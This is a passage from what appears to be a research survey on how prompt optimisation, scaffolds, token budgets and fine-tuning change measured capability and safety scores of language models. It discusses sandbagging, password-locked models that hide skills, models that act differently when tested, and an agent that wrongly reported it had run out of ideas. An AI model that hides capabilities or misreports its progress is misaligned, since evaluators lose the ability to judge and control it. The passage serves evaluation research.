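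The study examines whether kinds of edit carry over between tasks, so it doesn't show how many gains on held-out questions are real. But it makes a failure to transfer harder to interpret. If advice on reasoning helps with sequences and not with arithmetic, the gain on sequences could still reflect a real ability.

### When outside help is legitimate

A developer may reply that readable answers and supplied facts are legitimate because the finished product will have them too. For example, a hospital may put its own dosing rules in its system's prompt, and patients don't care whether the model learned those rules in training or from the prompt.

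This reply is right about the product, but the score then describes the model together with its prompt, and applies only where the prompt, the software that reads the answers and the kind of questions stay much the same. For example, an instruction to write "(C)" instead of "C" to match the MATH-500 answer key has little value outside that benchmark.

The reply is much weaker when wording raises scores by matching a judge's preferences. Users may share some of those preferences, perhaps for clear citations, and then they benefit too. But they gain nothing from a false assurance that the model has checked its work.

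### Telling the sources apart

The most direct check is to mark the saved answers again by another method. A program that treated 106 and 106° as equal would remove the six format cases from DeepSeek's result, and the gain would fall from 5.6 points to 3.2 if nothing else changed. For the panel that abstained, an evaluator could separately report the share of items it answered and its accuracy on those items. If a language model marked the answers, people can grade a sample without knowing which prompt produced each one.

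Re-marking is easier if the evaluator has a list of the questions whose marks changed. Mitra and Mahmud recommend reporting how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, because the total can hide both. On 49 questions about hearsay law, GPT-4o-mini gained eight correct answers and lost nine, so its total fell by only one even though 17 marks changed. Some answers change even when the same prompt is run twice, so the evaluator should also rerun the seed prompt for comparison.

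Testing the prompt on related tasks, especially ones with a different answer format, also helps to explain the gain. Advice to check units should still help with questions about electricity, whereas stating the speed of sound won't. If a mathematics prompt helps only when the answer has to go in a box, the gain probably came from following the answer format.

Reading the prompt can reveal supplied facts, formatting rules and copied questions. Mitra and Mahmud searched 19 final prompts for eight-word runs copied from the benchmark. They found none in 16, and only a stock mathematical phrase or an answer template in the other three. This search would miss a paraphrase. Copying is a real risk, since accuracy reached 95.3% when they deliberately gave the optimiser the test examples, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them.

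A suspicious passage may still have no effect, as the copied answers in the research agent's prompts suggest. To check, the evaluator can delete the passage and score the prompt again on held-out items. Lumer and colleagues did this on 100 tasks. The seed prompts scored 0.684, the full optimised prompts 0.767 and a version without the copied answers 0.731. They call the shortened version a "hand-written recipe", but it consists of the optimiser's own rules with the answers removed. The 0.036 difference between the full and shortened versions has a confidence interval from −0.021 to 0.096, so 100 tasks were too few to show whether deleting the answers made any difference.

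## Elicitation effort and measured capability

Too little work on a prompt can make a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompting, tools, scaffolds, extra computation or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), and elicitation effort is the amount and kind of that work. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under ordinary use and after strong elicitation. A model that scores 55% with a plain question and 80% with a tuned prompt, a calculator and five attempts has a gap of 25 points.

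In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, that on certain tasks elicitation made much more difference than the choice of model version.

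NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, defines elicitation as drawing out capabilities to the level that the evaluation's question requires, which is not always the maximum. For example, a test of how a customer-service product will perform needs only the prompt and tools that the product will have.

### A score as a function of effort

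The function $s(m,e)$ gives the score that model $m$ would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions with effort $e$. Effort has several dimensions, and an evaluator can put a lot into one and nothing into another.

| Dimension | Little effort | Much effort |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | The harness's default prompt | 1,000 candidates from an optimiser |
| Worked examples | None | Eight, chosen by a search |
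| Attempts | One | 32, with credit for any correct answer |
| Tokens | 1 million per task | 50 million per task |
| Tools | None | A command line and a Python interpreter |
| Scaffold | A simple loop that drops old messages | One that summarises old messages and keeps the model's reasoning |
| Fine-tuning | None | Training on solved examples |
| Staff time | An afternoon | Months of reading transcripts and fixing faults |

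Let $E$ be all the kinds of effort that the evaluator considers legitimate, which excludes putting the answer key in the prompt. The model's capability, relative to $E$, is the highest score that any of them would produce. An evaluator can try only a small part of $E$, which we can call $T$, and so

$$\max_{e\in T}\ s(m,e)\ \le\ \max_{e\in E}\ s(m,e)$$

More elicitation effort enlarges $T$, so the left side can only rise or stay the same. The inequality does not limit how far the right side can exceed the left. The best score found is therefore evidence of a lower bound on capability, not an upper bound.

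The evaluator should use the bottom of the confidence interval on held-out questions as the lower bound. This is about 76% for a score of 80% on 400 questions. Faulty marking or facts supplied in the prompt can still make the bound too high. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish capability as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation conditions, because a third party with a better harness or more compute may exceed the developer's figure.

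### Effort curves that cross

Suppose that two invented models take the same test, which is so long that chance errors are negligible.

| Effort | Model C | Model D | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 62% | 54% | C by 8 points |
| Best of 10 candidate prompts | 66% | 63% | C by 3 points |
| Best of 100 candidate prompts | 68% | 71% | D by 3 points |
| The same prompts, with tools and ten times the tokens | 69% | 80% | D by 11 points |

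An evaluator who compares the models at a single level of effort will prefer C in the first two rows and D in the last two. Both models get the same effort in each row, so equal search budgets don't establish which model is better, even though they remove the confound from unequal prompt work.

The elicitation gap is 7 points for C and 26 for D, so C suits casual users and D suits a company that will spend weeks on its system. An evaluator relying on any of the first three rows would wrongly conclude that D cannot reach 75%.

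### Prompts, settings and faulty connections

Prompt wording probably matters less for recent reasoning models on simple question-and-answer tests than it did for the models in older studies. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes running gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by a similar amount when the prompt and temperature stayed the same. However, the chess study by Lesort and colleagues shows that some recent models still gain from a prompt search.

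The connection to the model made more difference than the prompt. Companies that host the same open model sometimes return cut-off answers, impose lower token limits than they advertise, or reject requests when traffic is high. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked it wrong. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's chart for the open model GLM-4.6, which shows about 80% with the best hosts and less than 40% with the worst. A prompt optimiser would not find these faults. Somebody has to read the failed replies, so staff time belongs in the table of dimensions. Epoch AI normally clears up these errors before it publishes a score, so the range shows the possible effect of hosting faults rather than the actual error in its leaderboard.

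Worked examples can help one model more than another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on customer-service tasks and changed only the way the agent worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as well with worked examples as under any other arrangement, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had its second-worst result with them. Sonnet's lead over Haiku grew from one task to three. However, each task was worth one-fifteenth of the score, and the paper puts the noise in a single trial at 13 points, or two tasks. It also cites other researchers' warning that the benchmark's official worked examples for airline tasks overlap with its test items.

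### More attempts and more tokens

If a model solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts, it will solve it at least once in 32 attempts with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.05)^{32}\approx 81\%$$

Pass@$N$ is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $N$ attempts. It is a sensible measure when somebody can easily recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program. A student with 32 different answers to a mathematics problem and no way to check them is not much better off than with one.

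Epoch AI used repeated attempts to estimate how much of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, older models could solve. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5's pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N runs, was levelling off below 50% over 32 runs. All the available runs of all models together had solved 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that endless repetition would stay below 70%. That estimate applies only to repetition with the scaffolds used at the time, and a different tool or prompt could have let those models solve more problems.

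A token budget limits how long an agent can work on one attempt. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on private cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. It gains about 5.4 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings, and the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. Runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so one attempt is affordable, and the main expense is the many repetitions needed for a reliable estimate.

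A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested could finish with less than 30 million tokens on "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. This affects time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the current frontier's time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so progress over the past year looked about 60% steeper at the higher budget. In the invented example, D's curve likewise climbs faster than C's.

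Extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that agents gain most where they can check their own work, by running code or testing an exploit. In its earlier post, it also warned that METR's results might not show the same continued gains on all software tasks.

The effect of a token budget is also hard to separate from that of other elicitation choices. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave every model 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, automatic summaries of earlier work and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. Some of the gain may come from the summaries and extra submissions. This doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants a lower bound on capability, but one who wants the effect of tokens alone would have to vary the token budget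 and hold the rest fixed.

### How much the scaffold changes

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to fix real software faults, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the open model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes a major upgrade to Epoch AI's own scaffold in February 2026, so these figures are better evidence that scaffolds matter than of either model's ability. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, its developer's own coding product.

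The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. The score compares how many actions the model needs with how many people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, gives results for one model under two harnesses and six reasoning effort settings.

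| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for its models. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

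The plateau in the Standard column is misleading, because a change in another dimension added 37 points. Each step from low to maximum added less than the one before: 21, 16, 4.5 and 3.4 points. An evaluator with only this column could reasonably have guessed that Astra's limit was around 65%.

The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, so money is a poor measure of effort. The same is true of coding agents. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) compared three harnesses on 50 tasks and found up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task, although each model's success rate differed by at most 8 points between harnesses.

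OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness held back its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the explanation.

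ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare all developers' models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features built for it. Both uses are valid, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is an error. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On equal terms, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

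In June 2026, researchers working with Claude Opus 4.6 roughly doubled an agent's final score by changing its prompt and scaffold together. The agent had to write instructions for a smaller model that wrote poems, and to learn a hidden judge's preferences from a limited number of scores, a task much like prompt optimisation. In a short addition to the agent's prompt, the researchers told it that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible, and gave general advice on how to search. They also introduced a scaffold that replaced the agent with a fresh copy each time it tried to submit, and gave the copy a summary of the work so far.

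Simply ordering the agent to continue worked badly. In 13 of 15 such runs, it said it had run out of ideas or reached a plateau, with more than half of its marks unused on average. An evaluator who believed this would have recorded far too low a limit. However, the result comes from one family of tasks. The sentence about near-perfect scores also gave the agent true information that an ordinary user might not have, so some of the gain depends on outside help, like the speed of sound in the invented physics question.

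Other studies find much smaller effects. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) collects earlier reports of differences as large as 27 points, then reruns models in the same harness to measure how much scores vary without a harness change. On its main set of tasks, eight of twelve differences between two harnesses running the same model were within 5 points. Averaged over models, Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent scored within 2 points of each other. Ordinary coding harnesses may now be good enough that switching between them seldom affects scores much, whereas discarding a model's reasoning after every move in a long game is a severe handicap.

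The effect on rankings also varies. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the interval for the second runs from almost 0 to 0.58. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 model-harness combinations and also found that rankings changed with the harness. Crossing curves like those of C and D therefore seem to occur in practice, but few studies have enough tasks to establish any particular crossing.

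### Models trained to hide a skill

An ordinary model's true capability is unknown, so researchers cannot tell how much of it an elicitation method has recovered. They avoid this problem by training a model to hide a skill they know it has. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two ways to do this. A password-locked model learns from examples to answer correctly when the prompt contains a password and incorrectly otherwise. A circuit-broken model is trained further so that its internal signals also differ when the password is missing, which is meant to make the skill harder to recover.

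*The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, introduced the circuit-broken kind and tested three types of methods on both kinds without using the password. Prompting changes only the model's input text. Activation steering adds a signal to the model's internal calculations while it runs. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

| Test | What worked | What failed |
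|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, both kinds of model | Prompting | Steering |
| Writing code, circuit-broken model | Fine-tuning | Prompting and steering |

Combining techniques seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible. In the second row, which matters most for prompt optimisation, the model was able to write the code, but an evaluator limited to prompts would have reported that it could not.

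*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover a locked skill, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow part of the subject. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) often worked too, though less reliably.

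These experiments may make elicitation look easier than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that skills may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform, because of goals they developed in training or because of reasoning about their situation. The tests also can't cover skills nobody has yet seen, since researchers need to know the full score in advance to tell whether a method has recovered it.

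### Elicitation at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI runs elicitation experiments in all its main risk areas, including cybersecurity, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. Its researchers try prompting models to plan, giving them access to a command line or the internet, selecting among several replies, using agent scaffolds, and having copies of a model criticise each other's work. Their shared checklist includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping training and test data apart, and reporting failures as well as successes. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and expects some of the current norms for prompts and scaffolds to change.

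The NAAIMES guidance allows evaluators to iterate on prompts by hand or with a language model. It cites AISI's protocol, which divides the items three ways. Evaluators explore with two to five items, tune on 70% to 80% and keep 20% to 30% for the final score. The guidance calls these proportions a rule of thumb, and they leave very few test items in small benchmarks. A quarter of GPQA Diamond, for example, is about 50 questions, so a score near 75% would have a standard error of about 6 points. A test set of that size is large enough to detect a large elicitation gap, but too small to show that one prompt beats another by 3 points.

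AISI has more recently begun to report results across several token budgets. It is working on a "minimum informative budget", which it would find by checking whether the model can still complete harder tasks as the budget grows. This would catch an evaluation that stops too early, but scores that no longer improve with more tokens may still improve with a different scaffold, as the Standard column for Astra shows.

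Irregular proposes another way to choose a budget, which is to minimise the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This suits someone who has to solve many tasks economically. It is less convincing for estimating what an attacker could do, because one success may be worth far more to the attacker than that minimum cost.

### What prompt search can bound

Evaluators want an upper bound on capability when making decisions about risk, and the best score found cannot provide one by itself. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two things they might try to bound. Human-bounding elicitation covers the dangerous performance people could get out of a model by prompting it, building scaffolds or fine-tuning it, so the evaluator has to be better at elicitation than those people. Generalization-bounding elicitation covers what the model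 might do because something in its deployment inputs unlocks behaviour that the tests did not, which means allowing for a model that behaves differently when it matters.

A prompt search could support a human bound through an argument like this:

1. The people of concern can change only the prompt.
2. The evaluator's search was at least as strong as any search they will carry out.
3. The evaluator's best prompt did not reach a dangerous score.
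4. So those people will not reach one either.

Redwood Research illustrates the second premise with a team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone attackers. If the team has more people and more skill than a lone attacker, its failure suggests that a lone attacker would also fail. AISI similarly varies the expertise and computing resources of the attackers it models.

With prompt optimisers, it is easy to overestimate how well the second premise holds. GEPA and similar optimisers look for the prompt with the highest average score over many tasks, while an attacker may need only one success on one task and can run the search on that task alone, as Agrawal and colleagues did with code for graphics chips. If a thousand attackers each run a search, only one has to succeed. The first premise fails when the developer releases the model's weights, since anyone can then fine-tune the model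 and no evaluator can reproduce everything they might try. Better optimisers and scaffolds also appear after the evaluation, so Redwood Research limits the argument to fixed conditions and suggests repeating the tests as methods improve.

The second kind of bound is harder to establish with prompts. An evaluator might prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with requests, and argue that this training has removed most reasons for underperformance. For example, if a model avoids harmful tasks in general, the developer will see this during training and can train it away. Sandbagging may not show up, because a model could do it only on the few tests that matter most. Redwood Research therefore needs separate grounds for thinking it unlikely, such as a model's inability to plan it or scores that fit the trend of earlier models. Redwood judged that models at the time of its post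 could barely reason in this way, but those models are now old, so the judgement does not automatically apply to current ones.

A prompt search adds little to this argument. An optimiser relies on differences between candidate prompts' scores, and a model that underperforms whenever it recognises a test would score low on all of them. The unlocking input may also be too specific to find. A random string of eight lower-case letters would have about 209 billion possibilities, and a default OPRO run tries 1,600 candidates. The search is still worth running, because the multiple-choice results in *The Elicitation Game* show that a prompt can sometimes recover a skill without the password. Finding the skill would show that the model has it, but if the search finds nothing, the circuit-broken model that hid its coding ability is a reason to try fine-tuning before concluding that the skill is absent.

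Fine-tuning gives a stronger argument because it can change the model's behaviour directly. For this to work, the model must also underperform on the training tasks, and the training must penalise it for doing so. The first condition can fail if, for example, ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between training and testing, and the model sandbags on only one, which is in the test half. The second can fail if human demonstrations are worse than the model's best work, because imitating them would lower its score. It can also fail in reinforcement learning if the model avoids trying its best strategies, so that the training never rewards them. Redwood Research suggests having people propose strategies and check that the model carries them out. This would help with strategies people can think of, but the model's most effective approach may be one that no human would try.

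## Optimised prompts in safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks measure three things, and a prompt search affects each differently. A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, such as breaking into a company's network. A refusal test measures how often the model turns down harmful requests. A test of behavioural tendency measures how the model acts when it has a choice, for example how often it deceives the user.

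| Kind of test | What prompt optimisation does to the score | The worse error | Prompt condition that answers the safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Raises it towards the model's real ability | Too low a score, so a dangerous skill looks absent | The best prompts, tools and scaffolds that the people of concern could find, on a version that doesn't refuse |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Raises the refusal rate, often for harmless requests too | Too high a refusal rate, so the model looks safer than it will be in use | The system prompt that users will really meet, fixed before the test |
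| Behavioural tendency | Moves it up or down, depending on what the optimiser rewards | Too low a rate of bad behaviour | A varied sample of prompts from real use, plus a separate search for bad cases |

The opposite errors also do harm. A developer who overestimates a dangerous capability may withhold a harmless model, and one who underestimates how often a model refuses harmful requests may add rules that annoy users without making anyone safer. These mistakes are usually easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model.

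Let $s(m,p)$ again be the score of model $m$ with prompt $p$. A capability test needs the maximum of $s(m,p)$ over the prompts available to an attacker. A refusal test needs $s(m,p_d)$, where $p_d$ is the prompt the developer deploys. A tendency test needs the average $\sum_p \pi(p)\,s(m,p)$, where $\pi(p)$ is the share of conversations that use prompt $p$. An evaluator who reports one of these quantities as another misleads the reader, even if the measurement itself is perfect.

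### Dangerous capabilities that look absent

Suppose a developer has decided to add strong safeguards if a model solves at least 30% of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 18% with the default prompt and 41% with a prompt found by search. If the developer ran only the default prompt, it would release the model without the safeguards.

Refusals can also hide a capability. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions about a dangerous subject and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly, it scores 30%, even though it answered 75% of the questions it attempted correctly. If the refused questions are no harder than the rest, a prompt that stopped the refusals could raise the score to about 75% without giving the model any new knowledge. This is one reason evaluators prefer a helpful-only version of the model for such tests.

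The best evidence that weak elicitation can hide a dangerous skill comes from tests of token budgets. As described earlier, models solved some cybersecurity tasks only with a larger budget. The evidence that a weak prompt can also hide such a skill is indirect. Prompt searches have raised scores on harmless tasks by ten points or more, and there is no obvious reason why dangerous tasks should differ, but some recent models gained nothing from a search.

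### What developers promise about elicitation

Frontier safety frameworks are AI developers' published policies for finding and managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first published December 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

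One criterion is whether the company justifies its claim that its elicitation would match the efforts of real attackers. OpenAI scored 90% on it, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies 0%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on describing how later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, affect their capability assessments. No company scored above 25% for having outsiders vet its evaluation protocols. The scoring involves judgement. It also rates written commitments, so a company that scored 0% may still elicit its models thoroughly.

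Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is the framework that names "prompt optimization", and the 2026 version keeps the passage almost unchanged. The passage calls for "concerted efforts at capability elicitation", such as fine-tuning, several agents working together, prompt optimisation, and whatever tools help the model most. It says the resources for this work should match those available to the attackers in Microsoft's threat models.

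That is a sensible rule, but Microsoft doesn't say what resources it assumes the attackers have, as Stelling and colleagues also point out. The framework doesn't specify the number of candidate prompts, the token or staff budget, the optimiser or when to stop. Testing ten candidates or ten thousand could satisfy it, depending on how Microsoft imagines the attacker. It does require the evaluators to document their method, their assumptions and any doubts about the result's validity, so the company may have an internal record of how much effort they made.

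Microsoft first screens models on general benchmarks of reasoning, planning and software engineering, and only a model that shows frontier capabilities goes on to a deeper assessment. Microsoft's framework describes prompt optimisation as part of this second stage. Weak prompting during the screening could therefore lower a model's scores enough that it never reaches the deeper assessment. Microsoft reduces this risk by repeating the screening at least every six months, to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools.

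The 2026 edition also covers loss of control, meaning a model's ability to undermine human attempts to direct it or shut it down. Matching the attacker's resources gives little guidance in testing for this, because there may be no attacker. The evaluator has to consider what the model might do by itself. If the model hides a skill, a prompt search gives only weak evidence of whether it has that skill.

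### Refusals and the system prompt

A system prompt can greatly change a refusal score. *MinorBench* (2025) tests whether models refuse requests that are unsuitable for children. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of them with a prompt that gave no child-safety instructions and 97.0% with one that did. GPT-4o-mini also judged its own answers, though it is fairly easy to tell whether a reply is a refusal. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests whether an assistant built for one purpose turns away requests outside it. Llama-3.3 refused 18% of the plainly worded ones with a one-paragraph system prompt, 75% with six paragraphs and 71% with all eight. A Mistral model refused 89% with the first paragraph alone, so a short test prompt would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two models.

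A higher refusal rate can mean that a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or only that it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying yes-or-no decisions. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

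$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

A higher $d'$ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A lower $c$ means it refuses more readily, whether or not the request is harmful.

The study used 72 system prompts, covering eight kinds of instruction at three levels of detail, with three versions of each combination. Some prompts instructed the model to refuse unsafe requests, while others instructed it to answer directly where possible or to ask about unclear intentions. The study tested ten open models on 850 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which mixes 250 safe requests that look dangerous with 200 similar ones that are unsafe.

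All 13 models in the study refused more readily with the "refuse" prompts, where the average $c$ was 0.30, than with the "answer" prompts, where it was 0.55. The differences in $d'$ were small and varied between models. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, close to the average, lowering $c$ from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made models refuse more readily, with no significant effect on $d'$.

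The result is less certain for the strongest models, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 XSTest requests to limit cost. The judge was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which was given the reply but not the request. Its final labels agreed with one human rater's on 69% of 105 replies. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested each safety instruction alone, while real system prompts combine many.

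*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a system prompt designed to produce psychologically informed refusals. On XSTest, the prompt raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5% (39 more requests) and of safe requests from 13.2% to 24.0% (27 more). By the formulas above, $c$ fell sharply, from 0.45 to −0.04, while $d'$ rose only from 1.35 to 1.50, which could be due to chance with this many requests. The prompt made the model more cautious, but there is little sign that it improved the model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

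This matters for optimisation because many safety tests contain only harmful requests. On such a test, the prompt "Refuse every request" would get full marks. An optimiser could also settle on a less crude prompt that still makes the model refuse far too much, and this would not show in the score. The winning prompt might also list the benchmark's own categories of harm, which would raise the score without helping against other kinds of request. Choosing the best of many prompts also inflates the score somewhat. These studies compared fixed prompts instead of searching for the best one, so they show how far wording can move refusal scores, but not how much an optimiser would inflate them.

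To guard against this, the evaluator should include safe requests in both the selection set and the held-out set, report $H$ and $F$ together, and exclude some categories of harm from the search entirely. If $H$ rises on the categories used in the search but not on the excluded ones, the prompt has overfitted to the categories used in the search.

People also write prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and a high refusal rate on plainly worded requests is poor evidence of how well the model resists these adversarial prompts.

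### The prompt given to the judge

Refusal scores also depend on a second prompt, the one given to the language model that usually judges whether each reply is harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge each reply with twelve prompts that used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies marked as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt.

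Most of the variation came from wording. Half of the prompts told the judge to check a reply claim by claim and half told it to assess the reply as a whole, but this changed results by only about 3 points on average. Prompts with the same structure and framing but different wording could differ by up to 20 points. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under every prompt, while models in the middle often swapped ranks. Copyright was by far the most sensitive category, with a range of 40 points, compared with about 4 for chemical and biological harm. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from borderline cases such as paraphrased song lyrics, and the figures for the most dangerous subjects look steadier.

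Zhang had no human labels, so nobody knows which of the twelve prompts is most accurate. A developer could try several judge prompts and publish the lowest rate of harm, which in DeepSeek's case would cut the reported rate by almost two thirds without changing the model. The evaluator should choose the judge's prompt before seeing the results and use it for every system prompt and model compared.

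### Deception and other tendencies

For a tendency such as deception, there is no reason to look for the highest score. Suppose a model deceives users in 2% of ordinary conversations, and an optimiser finds a prompt under which it deceives them in 70%. If that prompt turns up in one conversation in 10,000, it accounts for about 70 deceptions per million conversations, compared with about 20,000 from ordinary use. The 70% figure is useful evidence that the model can behave badly in the right circumstances, but it doesn't estimate how often the model will. An optimiser that rewarded honesty could also find a prompt with a deception rate near zero, and a developer who published only that figure would hide both the 2% rate in ordinary use and the 70% rate under the first prompt.

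There is little evidence on how much wording affects safety tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cites differences of up to 76 points on capability tests from changes in prompt format. For safety tests, it calls this sensitivity "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect". That description fits the evidence on format, although the studies of refusals show large effects from prompts that tell the model to do different things.

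In a five-day project in mid-2026, participants in an AI safety training programme reworded questions from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 26 ways meant to preserve their meaning, and ran them on 14 models. They expected rewording to affect larger models less and deeper changes of wording to have larger effects, but found no clear sign of either. The results were very noisy. To allow for repeated runs, they used only two or three questions per test and ran each rewording four times. With two questions, that gives eight answers per model and rewording, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

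Phrasing a question as a hypothetical made models more sycophantic, especially the weaker ones, although a few old Llama models seem to account for much of that difference. The team warned that it had picked this result out of many. Nearly all the models' scores on the sycophancy test also varied more between wordings than between repeats of the same question. That is a reason to test several wordings, but the project is too small to estimate the size of the effect.

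### Optimisers that produce a less safe prompt

An optimiser can also change a model's safety when nobody is trying to measure safety. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used TextGrad to improve a system prompt for GPT-4.1 over 50 rounds. They counted harmful replies to 300 HarmBench requests that the optimiser hadn't seen. The training requests were also all harmful, so this is a severe test that doesn't represent ordinary use well.

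The outcome depended on what the feedback rewarded. When it came from a scoring model for helpfulness, the rate of harmful replies started at 7% and then stayed at or below 5% throughout the search, because the optimiser soon added safety instructions without being instructed to. That scoring model apparently counts some harmlessness as part of helpfulness. With two other scoring models, which the researchers chose because they count less harmlessness as helpfulness, the rate started at 8% and peaked at 24% and 27%. None of these runs involved tampering. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the feedback so that harmful replies earned high scores, the rate passed 50%.

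Each of these figures is the highest of 50 noisy measurements, so it is somewhat too high. But on 300 requests, luck would add only about 4 points to a rate of 8%, far less than the increases observed. A second optimiser gave a similar result with corrupted feedback, but all the experiments used the same model. A simple defence reduced the effect of one kind of tampering from 23 points to 7.

The untampered runs matter more for ordinary benchmarking, because a developer who optimises a prompt only for correct answers may weaken the model's refusals without noticing. If the developer then publishes capability scores from the optimised prompt and safety scores from a plain one, the scores come from different systems, and perhaps no single system has both the capability and the safety reported. Rerunning the safety tests with the finished prompt would fix this.

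### When a safety prompt is part of the system

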